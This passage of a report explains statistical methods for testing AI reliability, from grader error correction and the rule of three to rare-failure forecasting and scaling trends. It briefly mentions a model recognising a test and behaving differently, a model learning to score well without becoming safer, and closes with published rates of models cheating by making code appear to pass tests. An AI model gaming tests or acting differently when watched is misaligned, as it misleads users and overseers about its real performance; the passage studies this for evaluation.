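Solving this gives *p* = 0.03 ÷ 0.77, or about 3.9%. Of the 1,000 drafts, about 39 contain a serious error, and the grader catches 31 of those and misses 8. It also flags about 29 good drafts, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms. Good drafts far outnumber bad ones, so flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the 97%. If the grader clears 95% of good drafts, the true failure rate is 1.3%, but if it clears 98%, the rate is 5.1%. Both 95% and 98% would be plausible if the doctors had checked only 200 good drafts. The hospital therefore cannot yet support its claim of at most 5%, even though its best estimate is below that. The 80% matters less, since changing it to 70% or 90% would only move the result to 4.5% or 3.4%.

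The drafts that doctors check should come from the same version of the system and the same kind of patient as the test, because a grader that detects omitted drugs may miss subtle changes in meaning. If the corrected rate is negative, the grader has flagged fewer drafts than its assumed false-alarm rate alone would produce, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the share of all drafts that the grader flagged and adjusts it by the average difference between the grader and the doctors on a random sample. With this method, the hospital doesn't have to estimate the two accuracy figures separately. For example, if the grader flagged 24 of 400 sampled drafts and the doctors found errors in 16, the hospital would subtract two percentage points from the share flagged overall. The adjustment has a margin of error too, which shrinks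 as the doctors check more drafts.

### Calculate the margin of error

A test covers only some of the cases that the system will meet, so another set of similar cases would give a somewhat different score. Suppose the hospital checks 500 facts and finds that the assistant reported 90% of them correctly. If the checks are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

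The hospital would report a range from 87.4% to 92.6%. About 95% of ranges calculated this way contain the true value. The formula doesn't work for a test with no failures, because it would give a margin of zero.

But suppose the 500 facts come from 100 patients, with five facts each. If a patient's letters are badly scanned, the assistant may get several of that patient's facts wrong. When results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5 (0 means no connection and 1 means they always agree), the variance is multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The margin is multiplied by the square root of 3, which brings it to about 4.6 points, and the 500 checks give only as much information as 167 independent ones.

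If the required score is 87%, the hospital would accept the assistant on the first calculation, because the whole range is above that score. On the second, the range starts at 85.4%, so the evidence is not strong enough. Testers can detect the problem by repeatedly drawing 100 patients at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score each time. If the scores vary much more than the simple formula predicts, the checks are not independent. Testing more patients and checking fewer facts for each would then reduce the margin of error without adding to the number of checks.

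Comparing two models requires similar care. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a range from 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87 may be no better, because the ranges overlap. But if both models answered the same questions, the ones on which they differed are more informative. Suppose the second model got four questions right that the first got wrong, and the reverse never happened. If two equally good models differed on four questions, all four would favor the same model one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the second is better.

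A separate publication, NIST AI 800-3, proposes a more elaborate method, which estimates "generalized accuracy" with a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of individual questions. Generalized accuracy is how accurate a system would be on questions similar to the benchmark's, rather than on the benchmark's own questions. In an analysis of 22 language models on three benchmarks, the method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. According to Executive Gov, this precision depends on specifying the statistical model correctly. For a hospital testing one assistant, redrawing whole patients is simpler and probably sufficient.

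None of these margins covers mistakes in the test itself. If the answer key leaves out every drug that a patient stopped recently, a larger sample will only narrow the margin around a wrong result. The testers should therefore read a selection of the drafts, especially the failures and the odd ones. They may find that the model refused to answer or misunderstood the instructions. It may even have recognised the test, in which case it might behave differently with patients.

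### Report what others need to judge the result

ISED recommends that evaluators state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. They should also explain how they used automatic grading and how much of it people checked. Publishing the full test would let others repeat it and find its faults, but future models might then be trained on the questions, and attackers might learn how to misuse the system. ISED suggests publishing a description of sensitive items and sharing the details only with those who need them, such as the developer or a government institute.

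Marks warns that managers may take a pass as proof that they have dealt with the risk. In the TEVV-Athlon draft, NIST says that a system optimised for a benchmark may not do as well in the real world. NIST recommends combining several methods, including tests under real conditions. Marks would ask what the testers wanted to learn, why they chose their measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results and what they did not test.

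A useful report on the assistant would state that the automatic grader flagged 6% of 1,000 drafts, that the corrected failure rate is about 3.9%, and that the rate could plausibly be above 5%. It would also name the version tested and state that the drafts concerned adult inpatients with letters in English. The hospital's managers could then delay the launch until doctors have checked more drafts, or begin with a small trial in which a doctor compares every draft with the letters.

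## Bounding the rate of rare failures

Suppose doctors check 1,000 of the hospital assistant's drafts and find no error that could kill a patient. The observed rate of such errors is zero, and the usual formula for the margin of error also gives zero, but the next thousand drafts may still contain one. The test does, however, provide an upper limit on the rate.

### The rule of three

Let *r* be the share of all drafts that contain a fatal error. A draft picked at random is free of such errors with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* independent drafts are all free of them with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Testers usually set the limit at the rate that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

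(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*, and therefore:

*r* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3 ÷ *n* when *n* drafts contain no fatal errors. If the hospital finds none in 1,000 drafts, it can state with 95% confidence that they occur in fewer than 3 drafts per 1,000. *SignalCount* (2026), a method for estimating how many records match a description, uses 2.3 ÷ *n* because its limit is set at 90% confidence. One fatal error in the sample would raise the 95% limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

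As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, "95% confidence" that the failure rate is below a limit means that if the rate were above the limit, a test would have had at most a 5% chance of finding no failures. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit, but that chance also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

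Rare failures matter most in systems with many users. If a model answers ten million queries a day and one answer in a million is dangerous, it gives about ten dangerous answers a day. A developer who tries 10,000 queries before launch has only about a 1% chance (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of seeing a dangerous answer.

| Tests, all clean | 95% limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with ten million queries | Chance that this many tests would reveal a one-in-a-million failure |
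|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 | 63% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 | 95% |

The rule assumes that the test queries are a random sample of those the model will receive, so it stops applying when the users or the model change. It also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If a grader that catches only 80% of dangerous answers flags none in *n* queries, the limit on the failure rate rises by a quarter, to 3 ÷ (0.8 × *n*). Even a perfect test cannot show that a model never fails, because the limit stays above zero however many queries are tested.

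### Driverless cars, ten years after the RAND study

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

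A test with no fatal crashes is the most favourable case, because even a safe fleet will eventually have one. To measure a fatality rate to within 20%, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take almost 9 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. According to Fortune (2016), RAND's estimates ranged from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million.

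By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in several American cities without a human driver. At the 2013 fatality rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Waymo's comparison with human drivers combines deaths and serious injuries, so it doesn't give a fatality rate. Its cars were in about three crashes involving a death or serious injury, while average human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance in the same areas.

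This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes, and it came sooner than evidence about deaths could, because serious injuries are more common. Waymo did the analysis itself, but anyone can repeat it from the crash reports that the company must file with the federal regulator. Some details could shift the figures, but hardly enough to explain the difference between 3 and 58. For example, Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, and its cities have little snow. It is a further assumption that deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries.

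Kalra and Paddock asked whether test driving could prove self-driving cars safe before the public used them. Waymo's mileage doesn't refute their conclusion, because Waymo covered most of the distance after it had decided, on other evidence, that its cars were safe enough to carry passengers. It has also changed its software, so no single version has driven all those miles.

### The 1993 arguments against proof by testing

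By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show that a large aeroplane meets the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The limit is still reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

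Testing many copies of a system at once does not shorten the test enough to bound very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Ten thousand copies would run for 114 years, on average, before the first one failed.

Engineers could instead correct each fault as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first correction to under 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 corrections, but that finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

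Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testers find the most frequent faults first. Each remaining fault is harder to find, and correcting it improves the system less. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

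If a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, an observer with no earlier opinion of its reliability should put the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing at *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, that chance is 50% for another 1,000 hours but only about 0.1% for another million.

Later authors often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The pair replied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they had never set one, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main doubt was shifting from the number of tests to whether the simulator and the checks on its results were correct.

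The argument is sound, but it only rules out proving extreme reliability by watching a system run. It does not rule out using other kinds of evidence.

### Starting from earlier evidence

A company that has built similar systems before may have good reason to expect a low failure rate. Bayesian statistics can combine that expectation with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible rate, which nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". It then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes.

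Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1 draft in 10,000 contains a fatal error. The rule of three would require 30,000 clean drafts. But suppose earlier evidence makes the hospital 80% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 with a probability of 80% and just above 1 in 10,000 with a probability of 20%. After *n* clean drafts, the hospital's confidence is:

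0.8 × *e*^(−*n*/100,000) ÷ [0.8 × *e*^(−*n*/100,000) + 0.2 × *e*^(−*n*/10,000)]

This reaches 95% after about 17,300 drafts. The result depends heavily on the starting figure:

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean drafts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

A reviewer should ask where the starting confidence came from, because someone who is already 95% confident doesn't need to test. Littlewood and Strigini give a way to check it. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects, and there was no earlier reason to trust or distrust it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). To justify starting at 90%, the supplier would need eight comparable assistants, all known to make fatal errors in at most 1 draft in 100,000. Showing this for one assistant with the rule of three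 would take 300,000 drafts without a fatal error.

For driverless cars, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high initial confidence could reduce the necessary test mileage to a feasible level. Later researchers have extended the method to gradual launches, in which safe operation on a small scale justifies operation on a larger scale. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions work that applies evidence from one software version to the next, assuming the change was an improvement. But a new version of a language-model product can be worse than the last, as Asgari and colleagues found with AI-written consultation notes.

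Conservative Bayesian inference is most useful for moderate reliability targets, when the earlier evidence is documented and a reviewer can repeat the calculation with a lower prior confidence. For a one-in-a-billion target, nearly all the final confidence would have to come from the prior.

### Faster and better-aimed tests

Butler and Finelli noted that systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception to their argument. A flight controller receives about ten inputs every second, and each is a chance to fail. A system that receives one input a day has far fewer chances. If a computer can run each test of such a system in a tenth of a second, the average testing time before the first failure drops from over a million years to about 16 months.

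The hospital assistant is closer to this second system. A computer could generate three million drafts in a reasonable time, enough to bound the rate at one in a million, but doctors would need 250,000 hours, or more than 140 working years, to check them at five minutes each. An automatic grader is faster, but if it wrongly flags 3% of good drafts, doctors still have to check 90,000 false alarms.

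Importance sampling can reduce the work of testing by making failures more common and then correcting for the increase. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal calculations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They weighted each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the unsafe version's probability.

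Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer to a certain request one time in ten, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. In 500 attempts, the unsafe version gives about 50 harmful answers. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original is 0.05 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would probably produce no harmful answers.

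Angell and colleagues found that this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to produce estimates similar to those from drawing 10,000 answers to each request directly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when only its most predictable answer was counted. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

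The method has several limits:

- It requires access to the inside of the model, which a hospital that buys an assistant seldom has.
- Direct sampling could confirm the estimates only down to about one in 10,000, so much smaller figures depend on the method working equally well where nobody has checked it.
- The unsafe version may rarely produce some type of failure that the original does produce, and the estimate will then usually be too low.
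- An estimate for one request reveals little about similar ones. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from about one in a million to 19%.

The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does not need an unsafe version of the model. It samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare failure. Both methods estimate the rate of a failure that testers can already describe and recognise, and they do not search for unknown types of failure.

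### Using several models to check one another

If one model fails too often, a developer can run three and take a majority vote. Suppose each gives a wrong answer to one input in a million. The vote fails only when at least two are wrong on the same input. There are three possible pairs, so if the failures are independent, the chance is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. Under that assumption, testers could establish this rate by showing separately that each model fails on only about one input in a million.

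Independence is usually the assumption that fails. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Separately written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs, partly because programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that versions can fail together even if their makers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each of two models misses a drug allergy in 1% of patient records. If the misses were independent, both models would miss it in 0.01% of records. If all the misses instead occur in the 2% of records with badly scanned letters, and each model independently misses half of the allergies there, both miss it in 0.02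 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5% of records, which is 50 times as often.

Language models may well have more in common than the programs in that experiment, since their developers train them on much of the same text. A hospital should therefore measure how often the second model fails on drafts where the first has failed, instead of multiplying two separate rates. It can do this for common errors, but for very rare ones it would have to test the combined system, and the rule of three would apply again. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years, see no joint failure and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

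Redundancy is still worthwhile, because a second check that catches half of the errors halves the harm. It works best when the check is simple and unlike the system it checks, such as a program that copies allergies word for word from a structured field. The complicated part then doesn't have to be as reliable. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote their paper, British nuclear guidelines never allowed plant designers to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any further protection had to come from separate mechanisms.

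### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

A test without failures may still contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these to forecast failures among far more queries than anyone has tested. Their method has six steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. For each query, estimate the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the dangerous behaviour. A query that the model almost always refuses may have a *p* of one in a million.
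3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Keep the ten highest scores. The highest stands for roughly the top 1 in 1,000 of all queries, the next for the top 2 in 1,000, and so on.
5. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score above ψ.
6. Extend the line to *S* = 1 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use. The forecast score is −(ln *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*, and *p* = *e*^(−*e*^(−ψ)) turns it back into a probability.

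The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that lets flood engineers use a few decades of records to estimate the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, of which the Gumbel pattern gives a straight line on this scale.

In practice, a straight line means that ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the factor is two thirds:

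| Share of queries at least this risky | Probability of the dangerous behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Of 100,000 queries, the one most likely to produce the dangerous behaviour would then do so about once in 60 attempts. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have shown no instance of it.

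Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that try to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a bell curve, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

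For most of these tests, the researchers used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute, but real users could get the same information in many different words. In a smaller test that counted harmful content in repeated answers, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as were tested. They also assumed that queries in use come from the same source as those in the test, which is not true when attackers adapt to the model.

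Later tests have given mixed results. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for some queries to predict the worst case among others, and found the predictions reliable. But they extrapolated only from about 2,300 queries to 5,400. They also drew both groups at random from a pool of rewordings of 309 requests, so the groups must have contained versions of mostly the same requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, ran a harder test on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

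They trace such errors to two assumptions. One is that the line stays straight far beyond the data. If it bends, the forecast may be too high or too low. The other is that the test sample includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. In one of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one, so a forecast from the small sample missed the main danger. Random noise, by contrast, tends to make the forecast too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues got more overestimates than underestimates.

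Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to protect a password, and by about 3 on the toxic prompts when they changed the model as little as possible. The approach is promising, but a model might learn to score well without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in the password game and found no leaks in the trained model's longer answers.

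If the data lack a certain kind of query, adding more ordinary queries would not solve the problem, because they may carry no information about the missing kind. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of extrapolation methods, concludes that all of them need assumptions and that checking their performance is extremely difficult.

A developer can still use the forecasts to decide which behaviours to fix before launch, since a steeply rising line is a good reason to act. A regulator should not accept a forecast as an upper limit on the failure rate. If the developer suspects that a rare kind of query is dangerous, it can collect many examples and make a separate forecast for them, but this doesn't cover kinds of query that nobody has thought of.

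## Forecasting failures on new tasks and in new models

A limit on the failure rate holds only for the model and kind of input that testers tried. But the hospital may want to extend its assistant from discharge summaries to referral letters, or the supplier may announce a new model for next month. Nobody has test results for either, so someone has to forecast how the assistant will fail. For new tasks, researchers have predicted whether a model will succeed on each question and checked their predictions. Forecasts for new models rely mostly on trends, some of which have recently stopped holding.

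### Comparing what a task demands with what a model can do

An average score does little to predict whether a model will solve a particular problem. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, solves 79.8% of the problems on the AIME mathematics exam, but that figure doesn't distinguish the easiest problem from the hardest. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates tasks and models on the same scales.

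There are 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer. The method has four steps:

1. A language model rates each test question on every scale, following a written description of each level. A puzzle about what another person falsely believes might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic.
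2. The researchers give the questions to the model they want to study. They used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.
3. For each scale, they plot the model's success rate against the level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
4. They train a small statistical program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model will answer it correctly.

The ratings also help to explain a failure. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale and its ability there is only 2. Similarly, an assistant with excellent medical knowledge might fail on a patient with forty letters because it is poor at picking out the relevant one.

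Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions on 15 models, the best of which was OpenAI's o1:

| | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (chance of ranking a success above a failure) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Average gap between predicted and actual success rates | 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |

The two rows correspond to predicting cases and predicting rates. A program that predicted the model's average success rate for every question could get the overall rate exactly right, but its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than guessing. On new benchmarks, the predicted rates are still close to the actual rates, but the predictions for single questions are much less reliable.

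Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in their questions. The 63 tasks leave many combinations of demands untested, and few questions are too hard for the best models. They expect wider coverage to restore accuracy, but they haven't shown this. Most of their questions also resemble exam questions with a known answer. They included few tasks in which a model has to act over many steps, which is how companies increasingly use AI.

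### How much work a user could hand over

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses predictions to decide which questions to give to a model. The paper compares two cars. One detects every pedestrian by day but often misses them at night. The other detects more pedestrians overall but misses some at random. The first car is safer because its driver knows when to take over.

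One way to measure how predictable a model's errors are is to set a maximum error rate, then reject the questions that a predictor rates the model most likely to get wrong until the error rate on the rest falls below that maximum. The larger the share of questions left, the more useful the combination of model and predictor.

One study built 12 simple predictors for each of 41 models, using only the question and not the model's answer. Most performed close to chance, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. The best combinations kept a good share of the questions when the maximum error rate was 20%, but the share dropped sharply at 10%. At limits stricter than 5%, it was close to zero for every combination. Results were worse on a second benchmark, and different combinations performed best there, so a user could not have used the first benchmark to pick the best combination for the second.

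These results look much worse than those of Zhou and colleagues, probably because the questions were more alike. On their mixture of 63 tasks, even a simple predictor based on the wording of the question had an AUROC of 0.81, but comparable predictors were near chance within a single benchmark. Much of the accuracy on the mixture may therefore come from distinguishing easy types of task from hard ones. The situation of a hospital that uses its assistant for one type of task is closer to the single benchmark.

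Even an AUROC of 0.84 wouldn't be enough for strict limits. Take a model that fails on 16% of tasks, and assume that the predictor's scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. The share of tasks a user could hand over would be roughly:

| Maximum error rate | With an AUROC of 0.84 | With an AUROC of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 34% |
| 1% | 14% | 1% |

With the weaker predictor and the stricter limit, people would still have to do 99 tasks in every 100.

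### Agents that do not repeat their successes

Some of the error in such predictions is unavoidable, because a model may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require browsing the web and handling files. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, limited to the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors.

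If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The agents handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning.

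The researchers also asked the agents, after each task, how confident they were of having succeeded. Recent models' stated confidence matches their overall success rate noticeably better than that of earlier models. Recent models are also better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest are worse at it than earlier models. Across 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

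Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for judging agents in general, and models released this autumn may do better. Faulty tests also caused part of the apparent unpredictability. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty tasks from τ-bench, the agents' confidence matched their results better, because wrong answer keys had made agents look overconfident when they were confident and correct.

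### Scaling laws and sudden abilities

A forecast for a model that doesn't exist yet has to start from earlier models. The best-established pattern concerns loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next word a probability of *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. Developers average the loss over a large amount of text the model has not seen.

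In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computation, *C*, to train a model:

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Using ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. A developer can train several small models, fit this curve to their losses and forecast the loss of a far larger model. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss this way, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4 (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023).

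However, loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a smooth change in the average can hide abrupt changes in a particular ability. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) got fewer than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Nobody would have guessed the last figure from the small models' results. An unexpected ability can also bring an unexpected failure. For example, a model can damage a computer with its code only once it can write code that works.

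Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in ability seen in larger models come from the way researchers score answers. For example, a sum may count as right only if every digit is right. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the same models improved gradually with size. Over 92% of the sudden abilities reported on one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

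The same thing can happen with medical summaries. Suppose a summary needs 20 facts and the model's errors on them are independent. If the model gets each fact right 90% of the time, only 12% of summaries are free of errors. At 99% the share is 82%, and at 99.9% it is 98%. A hospital that counts only perfect summaries would see a sudden jump even if accuracy on individual facts rose steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right about the scoring, but this solves only part of the forecasting problem. Patients need the whole summary to be right, so for them the jump in perfect summaries is real. A forecaster can predict the jump only by finding a measure that improves smoothly beforehand and knowing how the small errors combine. In 2023, this was often easier to do after the jump had already happened.

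### A break in the loss trend

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, seven times as fast. Anyone who extended the old trend in February would have forecast a drop of about 0.02 by November, but at the new rate the drop is about 0.12.

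This does not refute the scaling laws, which relate loss to computation for a given method of training. The trend over time also depends on how much computation a company buys and how quickly its methods improve. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information explains most of the jump. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It then applied two years of research at once. The comment offers this as a default explanation, not as established fact. If it is correct, a well-informed outsider could have expected some acceleration, but not from the published loss figures alone.

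OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

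Conversely, the recent break in OpenAI's loss trend does not appear in two indices of ability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Loss is therefore a poor basis for forecasting how often a finished product will fail.

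Trends in ability are more directly useful, but they can also break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a sound method of examining them by fitting several curves to part of the data and checking which best predicts the rest. By April, three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models that reason at length before answering.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. If that continues, tasks that this year's models fail may be routine next year. But a model still fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its horizon, and the trend does not show whether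 those failures will be harmless or dangerous.

### Whether a developer's name predicts cheating

A model can also fail a task by cheating, for example by making a program appear to pass its tests without fixing it. Buyers might hope to judge this risk from the developer's reputation. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These are the three lowest and the two highest of the published rates:

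| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A buyer who used Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate to forecast Gemini 4 Neon's would have been wrong by 55 percentage points. The rate for Anthropic's model would have given a much closer forecast. The gap between the two Google models may not reflect a change in the company's standards, because they are from different generations and Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line. Five rates are too few to separate the effects of generation, size and training, but they show that a buyer cannot safely use one Google model's cheating rate to predict another's.

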